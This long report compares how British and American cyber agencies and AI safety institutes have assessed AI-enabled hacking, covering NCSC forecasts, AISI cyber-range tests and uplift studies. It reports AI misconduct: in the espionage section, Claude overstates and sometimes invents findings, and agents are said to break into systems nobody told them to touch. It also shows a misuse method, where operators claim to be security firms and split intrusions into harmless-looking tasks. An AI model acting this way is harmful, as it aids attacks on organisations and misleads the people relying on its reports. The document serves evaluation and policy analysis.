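# How Government Cyber Agencies Have Assessed AI-Enabled Hacking, and Whether They Would Have Tested AI Models Without AI Safety Institutes

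## Cyber agencies, AI safety institutes and the question of what would have happened anyway

Since 2023 governments have tried to judge how far artificial intelligence helps people break into computer systems, mostly through two kinds of public body. Cyber agencies, which defend networks or gather signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications), have mostly published warnings, forecasts and advice. AI safety institutes, which governments began to set up in late 2023 to test advanced AI models for serious risks, have run experiments to measure how far particular models get with hacking tasks. The institutes' founders were also worried about biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. But hacking was already the cyber agencies' business, so they might have tested the models themselves if nobody had founded the institutes.

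### The bodies and their duties

Britain's cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has operated since 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service. Its staff write guidance for businesses and the public, help organisations recover from attacks, and lead the country's defence against state hackers and criminals. The NCSC is also the National Technical Authority for cyber security, the government's own source of expert judgement on the subject. Testing AI models would fit that role but is not a required part of it.

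The United States splits the duty between the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA, a civilian body within the Department of Homeland Security, was created by an act of 16 November 2018 to protect critical infrastructure from physical and cyber threats (CISA, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, 2018). It serves the operators of facilities such as water plants, hospitals and power stations, and its tasks include assessing the risks they face (CISA, 2024). The NSA is the American counterpart of GCHQ and describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). It therefore has reason to care how well a model hacks, both because an enemy might use the model and because the NSA might use it itself.

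In September 2023, five weeks before the British institute opened, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center in a speech covered by the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Its remit was security rather than model testing. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* quotes Nakasone defining AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The centre's current page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, keeps that definition and explains it as guarding training data, models and the development process against attack, theft and damage. An agency can do this work without measuring how much the models help hackers.

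The British institute grew out of a temporary body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee. Its founding paper followed on 2 November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In that paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science ministry set the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and named four areas for early tests:

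- abilities that help malicious people, including cyber-criminals and anyone seeking chemical or biological weapons
- harms to society, such as manipulation and discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their models
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain an AI system.

The ministry reported that some experts feared "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences" from a loss of control over AI. Hacking was one entry in a long list. The institute had no regulatory power, and the ministry said the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a developer's decision to release one.

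DSIT also argued that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for state testing but does little to justify a new body, at least for hacking, since GCHQ already held most of that knowledge. DSIT gave a better reason later in the same paper, when it suggested that the institute could be a trusted intermediary for AI companies that hesitate to share information with government or with each other. An intelligence service might have found that role harder to fill.

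The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out.

The US AI Safety Institute dates from the same week in November 2023 as the British institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In 2026 the federal government began saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*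 (Terrill, 2026). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's centre had changed its name to match.

CAISI's mandate leans more towards national security and competition with other countries than the British institute's does. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence, helps to write security guidelines, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. The mandate does not explicitly mention loss of control. On paper,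 then, much of CAISI's work is close to what would have concerned a cyber agency anyway.

### Two ways of answering one question

Suppose a minister asks whether AI can help a novice break into a company. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

Analysts at a cyber agency would write a threat assessment, an intelligence judgement of what attackers can do or will do. They would collect reports of recent break-ins, conversations from criminal forums and any secret intelligence they had, then debate what it showed. They might conclude that over the next two years AI is likely to help novices break into poorly defended companies, mainly by improving their scam emails. In British intelligence writing, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent.

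Testers at an institute would answer with a capability test. They might recruit 60 office workers with no security training and ask them to reach the payroll server in a cyber range, which is a simulated company network. All 60 could use the internet, and 30 would also get an AI model, Model X. If 3 of the 30 people with only the internet reached the server by the end of the day, and 12 of the 30 with Model X did, the success rate would rise from 10 to 40 per cent. The uplift, meaning the improvement from using AI, would be 30 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be wide, from about 9 to 51 points. The testers might then let Model X attack the network ten times with nobody directing it, and find that it reaches the server twice.

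The threat assessment covers factors that no cyber range contains, such as criminals' habits and preferences, improvements in companies' defences, and the possibility that a novice who could break in never tries. It also covers future threats. But it concerns AI in general, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards. Outsiders cannot rerun it and can rarely see the evidence behind it. Much of that evidence comes from past attacks, so analysts have little to go on before a model is released.

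The capability test has roughly the opposite strengths. It ties a measured effect to one model, and other testers can repeat it before the public gets access. It cannot show whether anyone will carry out such attacks, or whether they would work against a company with alert security staff. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing, warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. The institute added that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do, which happens when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability.

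Comparing people with and without a model is only one way to test capability. AISI also gives models automatically graded puzzles that require breaking into a small system to find hidden text, runs them on cyber ranges, and asks specialists to defeat their safeguards. It has used the two-group design in biology, where non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The method is still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), issued in November, invited comments on a first draft of guidance for measuring uplift.

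Testers want threat intelligence to help them choose tasks that real attackers face, and analysts could better forecast AI's effect on crime if they knew what current models can do. This mutual benefit is the best general reason to expect that cyber agencies would eventually have started testing models without AI safety institutes. Whether they would have done so has to be judged from the historical record.

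### No testing, later testing or different testing

What the institutes added is a counterfactual question. Answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had founded them, and only what happened can be observed. The answer has practical value for a government that funds both a cyber agency and an institute, because it would help show what the country would lose by closing the institute.

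One possible answer is that no government would have tested AI models for hacking ability without the institutes. A single agency programme that began without an institute's prompting would be enough to refute this. Evidence for it would be agencies that had the skill, money and model access to run tests but only wrote about the threat.

A less drastic possibility is that the agencies would have started later, perhaps after a serious attack or an alarming new model. The effect of a delay depends on how fast the models improve. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year delay would have missed three doublings, an eightfold increase. Testers could have filled some of the gap by testing old models later, and AISI's own trend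 lines include models released before the institute existed. But it would have been too late to warn developers before those models were released.

Without the institutes, the agencies might have tested AI models just as early, but differently. An intelligence service might have kept its results secret, concentrated on foreign models or on attacks against government networks, and not tested whether a model can copy itself to another machine. If so, the institutes' contribution lies in what they tested for and whom they told. Testing that was both later and different seems at least as plausible as either change alone.

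Cyber agencies' failure to test AI models after November 2023 is little evidence of what they would have done without the institutes, because a sensible agency leaves the job to an institute once one exists. The two kinds of body also work together. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), British officials describe the NCSC as working closely with AISI. The US institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 for joint research and testing on national security risks, following a presidential memorandum that autumn. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA and CISA among the first members, with the institute as chair. Better evidence comes from what agencies did before the institutes opened, from countries where the institute was small or absent, and from what happened once a government handed the testing to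 an agency.

### Five features of institute testing

The word "testing" is loose enough that an agency could claim to have tested AI after only a tabletop exercise. The work the institutes set out to do has five defining features, and an agency's work may have only some of them.

| Feature | Present when | Absent when |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on tests of named models | Staff run a particular model on hacking tasks and record the results | Analysts judge "AI" in general from reports and intelligence |
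| A start before release | Testers have access while the developer can still change the safeguards | Work begins when the model is already on sale |
| Repetition across developers | Rival models face the same tasks and get comparable scores | One exercise involves one company's model |
| Published results | Outsiders can read the findings and a description of the method | Findings go only to ministers or staff with security clearance |
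| Models acting on their own, as well as misuse | Tests also cover what a model does without a human attacker, such as copying itself | Tests cover only people using a model as a tool |

The institutes do not fully meet this standard, and it would be unfair to hold the agencies to a stricter one. The AI Safety Institute was fairly quick to start testing models before release, saying in its third progress report, in early 2024, that it had begun such tests for harmful capabilities. It was slower to publish. Its first public account of overall trends appeared in December 2025, two years into the work, and left out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The account also pooled results to show general progress and did not compare developers. More recently the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has published findings about named models. It found that two Chinese models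 with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Of the five, what models do on their own is probably the subject a cyber agency was least likely to take up without help. Threat analysis starts from an adversary, and a model that escapes a test environment has no adversary behind it. In October 2026, the NSA, CISA and CAISI were among the bodies that issued joint guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions outside the user's intent, for example by breaking into a system nobody told them to touch. The guidance offers ten practices for handling such incidents during evaluations. But it came three years after the British institute put loss of control on its list, and an institute helped write it, so it doesn't show whether the NSA and CISA would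 have reached the topic without one.

The main difficulty with all the evidence is that GCHQ and the NSA do much of their work in secret. Either could have tested models for years without leaving a public trace. CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, which leaves room for another body to run classified ones. The public record therefore probably understates what the agencies did. This weakens any argument that they would have done no testing without the institutes, or would have started late, because both arguments rest on a lack of public evidence. Indirect evidence helps a little. For example, a government that orders an agency to build a test probably thinks it lacks an adequate one. Secrecy is much less of a problem for the claim that the agencies' testing would have been different, because neither the public nor other researchers can examine a secret test, however well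 the agency ran it.

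## The NCSC's forecasts of January 2024 and May 2025

The NCSC published its first forecast of AI's effect on hacking on 24 January 2024, nearly twelve weeks after the science ministry launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. It published its second on 7 May 2025, and reported no test of a named model in either. Both assess the threat from attackers in general, and enough time has passed to check several of their judgements against real attacks. Their accuracy is relevant to whether the NCSC would have tested models without the institute, because an agency that forecasts well from intelligence alone has less reason to build a testing programme.

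### How the NCSC makes an assessment

A unit called NCSC Assessment writes these forecasts. According to the 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its analysts combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources into a short list of key judgements.

The unit follows the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office leads the development of the intelligence analysis profession across the British government. One of these standards is the probability yardstick, a scale that matches words for likelihood to ranges of percentages. Analysts use these words instead of exact figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than the evidence allows, according to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*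 (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts the chance at 22 per cent has to round up or down. "Realistic possibility" is probably the easiest term to misread, because on the yardstick it means just under even odds, while in ordinary speech it could mean one chance in ten.

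PHIA also has a scale for confidence, which is separate from probability. Someone who has examined a coin can give heads a 50 per cent chance with high confidence. An analyst with two old reports about a foreign weapons programme might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because the next report could easily change the estimate. PHIA's analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The NCSC included no confidence ratings in either forecast. They would have been useful to readers because AI can change within months.

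### January 2024: better phishing and no breakthrough

The NCSC opened its first forecast with a policy comment on the Bletchley summit, where international leaders had discussed AI's benefits and security risks. The NCSC added that the British government was evaluating those risks, but it did not mention the new AI Safety Institute or name any AI model in the forecast. The comment is separate from the analysis and proves little about why the analysts did the work. But it makes the forecast poor evidence of what the NCSC would have written if governments had taken no interest in AI safety.

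The analysts' central judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in a press release the same day.

The main example was phishing, which means sending fake messages that trick people into giving up a password or installing malicious software (malware). Generative AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often expose such messages. Better messages get criminals into more company networks, and some of those criminals deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The analysts concluded that easier access would *likely* contribute to the global ransomware threat, but the NCSC's press release said that better access and targeting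 *will* contribute to it. "Likely" on the yardstick means a 55 to 75 per cent chance, so the press release presented a probable outcome as certain. Most people who heard about the forecast probably heard the press release's version.

The analysts also expected AI to help thieves pick out the valuable parts of stolen data, and to help attackers find devices whose owners had not yet installed security updates. They set out the overall effect in a table covering three classes of attacker and five stages of an attack. Three of the stages show the pattern best:

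| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |

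An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and lateral movement means spreading from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network. On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift". The analysts expected uplift in exfiltration (copying the stolen data out) for all three classes. In reconnaissance (researching the target), they expected uplift for novices and moderate uplift for the other two classes.

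None of these ratings has a unit, so another team could not reproduce "moderate uplift" as it could the result of a capability test. The malware row also fits badly with the text below it, where the analysts wrote that it was highly likely that any limited uplift in malware and exploit development would go only to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC did not explain the mismatch, but the low base may reconcile the two, since someone who could write no malware at all may improve a good deal and still be harmless.

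In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI might generate malware that evades security filters, but only if it was trained on high-quality examples of exploits. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states held enough malware to do this. Few other attackers had the data, the money and the combined expertise in AI and hacking, so more sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain limited to well-resourced groups. The more advanced of these uses were unlikely to appear before 2025. Later, criminal and commercial markets would almost certainly spread better tools to anyone willing to pay.

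All of this assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period, which the NCSC defined as AI with a transformative impact on society, such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Under PHIA's analytical standards, analysts should separate judgements based on information from those that rest on assumptions, and understand what would change if an assumption proved wrong. The NCSC followed these standards. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits, and recommended keeping the assumption under review.

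But the forecast gave no probability of a breakthrough, and did not say who would review the assumption or what they would look at. A minister worried about surprise would most need to know these things. Repeated tests of new models are an obvious way to check such an assumption, because they can show a jump in ability before attackers use it. The forecast therefore depended on something like the institute's work here, whether or not the NCSC thought of it that way.

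### May 2025: software flaws and a warning of surprise

Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second forecast at the NCSC's CYBERUK conference, said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. This limits what readers can infer from the lack of model tests in the public version. The analysts may well have seen test results and left them out, since the British institute, which works closely with the NCSC, had been testing models for over a year by then.

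The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis from phishing to software flaws. It judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, meaning the use of AI to find flaws and write code that exploits them. When a flaw is known, attackers race to strike before system owners install the fix. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. For zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no fix, AI would highly likely help skilled attackers who could adapt existing models or build their own.

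The analysts also forecast a "digital divide" between computer systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that do not. They saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and concluded that a divide was almost certain. This follows, because a chance of at most 5 per cent that everyone has access means a chance of at least 95 per cent that someone does not. The forecast was also very safe, because few security tools have reached everybody and the NCSC did not define how wide the gap would have to be.

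The NCSC also went further, judging that there was a realistic possibility (40 to 50 per cent) of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. This forecast is hard to score because it cannot be judged right or wrong if defences improve.

The May 2025 forecast dropped the 2024 assumption of no breakthrough and stated instead that AI and its use in hacking were changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely". This was more candid, but the forecast does not describe the surprise or any early signs to look for. The statement is a warning not to rely too heavily on the rest of the document, roughly equivalent to a low confidence rating.

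The NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop advanced attacks automated from start to finish by 2027, and wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved. It expected those people to keep automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or rewriting malware to avoid detection.

A capability test from the same spring gave similar evidence. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, then built 50 new challenges covering the phases of an attack. Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 12 of them. It solved six of the eight easy challenges, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the model could not carry out an end-to-end attack, and that current AI offered attackers greater speed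 and scale rather than disruptive change. These results would have given an NCSC analyst little reason to change the forecast. A series of such tests might have helped, since the rate of improvement matters more than a single score when forecasting over a year ahead.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Four months after the second forecast, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

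The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Software they had built divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit, while a human took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the exploitation. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other internal systems and worked out which gave access to what. In another sequence, Claude spent two to six hours searching and copying a database, while a human took five to twenty minutes to approve what to take.

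This comes close to the attack that the NCSC thought unlikely, but it does not fit the description, because people selected the victims and decided at several points whether to continue. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign suggests the NCSC was right that skilled people still had to be involved, at least in September 2025. But it was only narrowly right, in large part because of a fault that better models might not have.

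The campaign is stronger evidence against the 2024 forecast, whose rating for lateral movement by highly capable states looks like the clearest error in either document. The NCSC expected AI to provide minimal uplift there in the two years to January 2026. In September 2025, a state-sponsored group used an AI model for most of its lateral movement. The NCSC's definition of the threat included volume, so greater speed and scale should count as uplift even if a well-resourced team already knew how to do this work. The forecast assumed no breakthrough in AI, but that does little to explain the error, because the models of September 2025 had not transformed society in the NCSC's sense.

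The argument about data also held up poorly. In 2024 the analysts had written that training AI on quality data would remain crucial to using it effectively in cyber operations, but the hackers didn't train a model. They used a commercial one with mostly open-source security tools, and put their own engineering work into connecting the parts. The NCSC had partly corrected its view by May 2025, when it expected most groups to use or repurpose available models, but it still listed quality training data among the things an attacker needed to exploit AI fully.

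### The criminals' zero-day exploit of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, reported a zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case they had found. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The script worked because a developer had written in an exception that contradicted the security rule. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe inputs and tend to miss logic errors like this, which language models can sometimes spot by inferring what the developer intended.

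Google inferred AI's role from the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The criminals had planned to attack many victims at once. Google believes its discovery may have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the attack.

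The case supports the NCSC's decision in 2025 to put software flaws first, but it fits less well with the NCSC's view of who would benefit. In the forecast, the NCSC linked better zero-day discovery to skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own, and expected only highly capable states to achieve AI's full potential in advanced operations. The attackers in this case were criminals, and nothing in Google's account suggests that they had built a model. But one exploit that needed stolen passwords and may have been botched falls far short of AI's full potential. The case does not count against the 2024 forecast, because its two-year period had ended in January.

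Google also found good evidence for the NCSC's judgement that attackers would almost certainly keep experimenting with partial automation. A group with suspected links to China had used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security firm. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Other attackers had tried giving a model access to a library of over 85,000 past vulnerabilities. This last experiment suggests that the NCSC's point about data still partly holds, because good examples of flaws remained useful to attackers, though they could now supply them in the prompt instead of training a model on them.

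### Has the number of attacks gone up?

The NCSC's most confident judgements, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks, are hard to check. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the agency's figures for the year to 31 August 2026: 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, 337 of which needed its support and 80 of which it rated nationally significant. For large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and attacks on software exposed to the internet. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* counts the attacks on critical infrastructure between January and May 2026 that were linked to hostile states.

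None of these totals separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. They also depend on how many victims come forward and how closely officials look. The 88 per cent figure is some evidence for a narrower claim, the NCSC's prediction in both documents that AI would mostly improve existing methods, since attackers in 2026 were still getting in through phishing, stolen accounts and known flaws.

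The ransomware forecast has similar problems. *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning* (Muncaster, 2024), published a fortnight after the first forecast, noted that criminals extorted at least $1 billion from victims in 2023, then a record. That figure can serve as a starting point, but payments can fall while attacks rise if more victims refuse to pay. The NCSC had also predicted only that AI would likely "contribute" to the threat, which would be true even if AI only helped one gang write better emails. The agency's later press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its next sentence pointed to the January 2024 assessment, but that assessment was a forecast and cannot show that its own predictions came true.

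The best evidence on software flaws dates from November 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's current head, noted that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand in a month. This strongly supports the judgement that finding flaws would be AI's most significant contribution. Yet experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). In May 2025 the NCSC had thought it almost certain that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Exploitation may still have risen to a lesser extent, but the forecast is much better supported on attackers' abilities than on the number of attacks.

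### Scoring "unlikely"

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. "Unlikely" covers 25 to 35 per cent, so 30 per cent, or 0.3, is a fair value for the NCSC's judgement about fully automated attacks:

- If such an attack happens in time, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.
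- If it does not, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

A forecaster who says 30 per cent should expect to score 0.49 three times in ten, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50 per cent. Suppose two forecasters each judge ten separate events, of which three happen. One says 30 per cent every time and the other says 60. A comparison based on only one of the events that happened would favour the second forecaster, who scores 0.16 against the first's 0.49. But the first does better over all ten, averaging 0.21 against 0.30.

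A single surprise is still some evidence against a forecast. If one forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 30, and the event happens, the odds that the first was right rather than the second should double. That is a reason to look harder at the NCSC's methods, but far from enough to dismiss them.

By the same measure, an "almost certain" forecast, taken as 95 per cent, scores 0.9025 if the event does not happen. If attacks on unpatched systems turn out not to have increased by 2027, that would hurt the NCSC's record nearly twice as much as a fully automated attack would, though it would get much less attention.

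It is too early to give the automation forecast a final score, because "to 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, and neither date has passed. The wording also means that fair-minded judges could give the same events opposite scores. The NCSC did not define "advanced", and it referred to the *development* of such attacks, which could happen in a laboratory. On that reading, AISI's cyber range tests are relevant evidence, but on a stricter reading only a real attack would count.

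Vague forecasts are also too easy to get right. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 document contain the words "almost certainly", and some were hardly in doubt, such as the claim that AI would continue to make parts of hacking more efficient. A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting things that everybody expects. A fairer test would compare the NCSC's probabilities with those of other forecasters on the same precisely worded questions. One good question would be about the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation, which can be measured in days.

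The NCSC has kept revising its views. In June 2026 it judged that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That autumn it published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, and in its annual review it considered an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028. The ransomware forecast is better than most of the earlier ones because it describes an event that people could recognise. In December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes a much larger change than its earlier phrase "evolutionary not revolutionary".

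### How practitioners received the forecasts

Security practitioners mostly welcomed the documents. Muncaster, writing for company security chiefs in February 2024, thought the first one valuable because so much talk of AI threats came from companies with products to sell, which made it hard to tell real dangers from hype. The specialists Muncaster interviewed agreed with the NCSC but added their own worries. Jason Nurse of the University of Kent stressed that AI could automate the search for vulnerabilities, which the NCSC put first in its May 2025 forecast. Nurse also considered deepfakes a more pressing problem than malware that adapts to its victim. Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin of Sumsub, a technology firm, thought security chiefs should begin by working out which kinds of attacker they face, and the NCSC's table is well suited to that.

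The second forecast got a similar reception. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them* said many of the 2024 predictions had come true, without listing any, then gave advice on staff training and stricter access controls. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* came closer to criticism, noting that the NCSC had not said which businesses were most likely to suffer. That was a serious omission for any company trying to judge whether it was one of them.

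None of these articles raised the question of which AI models the NCSC had in mind, and their readers had no reason to ask. A hospital or a retailer cannot change a model's safeguards, and it defends against a convincing fake email in the same way whichever model wrote it. The NCSC listed its intended readers at the end of each document: businesses of all sizes, the public sector, sole traders and security professionals. It did not list AI developers, who would have had the most use for a test of a named model. If the NCSC had started testing models on its own, the demand would probably have had to come from inside government, because its intended readers were not asking for tests.

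## The British division of labour in 2026

By 2026 AISI and the NCSC had largely split Britain's work on AI and hacking, with AISI measuring what models could do and the NCSC advising organisations on how to protect themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI blog post of May 2026, similarly describes AISI as tracking the rate of progress to help governments prepare, then working with organisations like the NCSC "who publish advice to businesses".

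### GCHQ and the Taskforce of 2023

GCHQ, the NCSC's parent service, had a part in AISI's origins. In September 2023 AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced an advisory board that included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The other members included Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security; and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. For its early work on hacking, the Taskforce partnered with Trail of Bits, a private American security firm.

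AISI's early technical staff came mostly from AI research. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers. The best-known move from GCHQ came later, when Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's director.

The head of GCHQ knew of the plan to test models in 2023, and the work still went to a civilian ministry. It is therefore very unlikely that the NCSC acted as it later did because the intelligence services hadn't thought of testing models. GCHQ's seat on the advisory board doesn't show, however, that it did any of the Taskforce's testing.

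### Seven models on two ranges

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, one of the institute's researchers explained that AISI often had only a short period of access to a new model before release, so it chose early on to automate its tests. In 2023, when many evaluators were still grading models' written answers, AISI went almost straight to capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that it graded automatically.

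Each of these puzzles tests one or two skills, whereas a real intrusion needs dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore commissioned two cyber ranges and reported the first results in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a March 2026 paper on seven models. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant.

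The best of the seven on the company network was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Accounts of its score differ, partly because there are several true figures:

- 9.8 steps is its average with a smaller allowance of processing.
- 15.6 steps is its average with a larger allowance. AISI later rounded this to 16.
- 22 steps is its best single attempt.

The first three of these numbers appear in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, anonymous notes on a post that AISI wrote with the NCSC. A figure of 18 steps also circulates, but it comes from *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a summary written by a language model, and matches none of AISI's results. It is probably a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the 18 months over which AISI compared the models.

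Models improved quickly over those months, as the leading model at the start averaged fewer than two steps. The larger allowance alone raised Opus 4.6's average by 59 per cent, and an attacker needs only money, not extra skill, to use it. A full attempt cost about £65, though no model finished the range.

AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need varies between sources. The notes on the joint post give 14 hours, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, gives 20 hours for the same range. The difference doesn't affect the count of steps, but it would noticeably change a comparison between the cost of a model and the cost of a hired hacker.

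On the industrial range the models did much worse. The newest were the first to make any consistent progress, and some found approaches the designers had not expected. The notes also list general weaknesses: models lost track of long operations, struggled with specialist work such as cryptography, and gave very different results from one attempt to the next. They also set off noticeable security alerts, so a company with good monitoring would have had a fair chance of catching them.

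### Mythos and GPT-5.5

These results were out of date within weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI found that it could finish the company range.

| Model | AISI's report | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Average of 15.6 steps, never finished | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Average of 22 steps, finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
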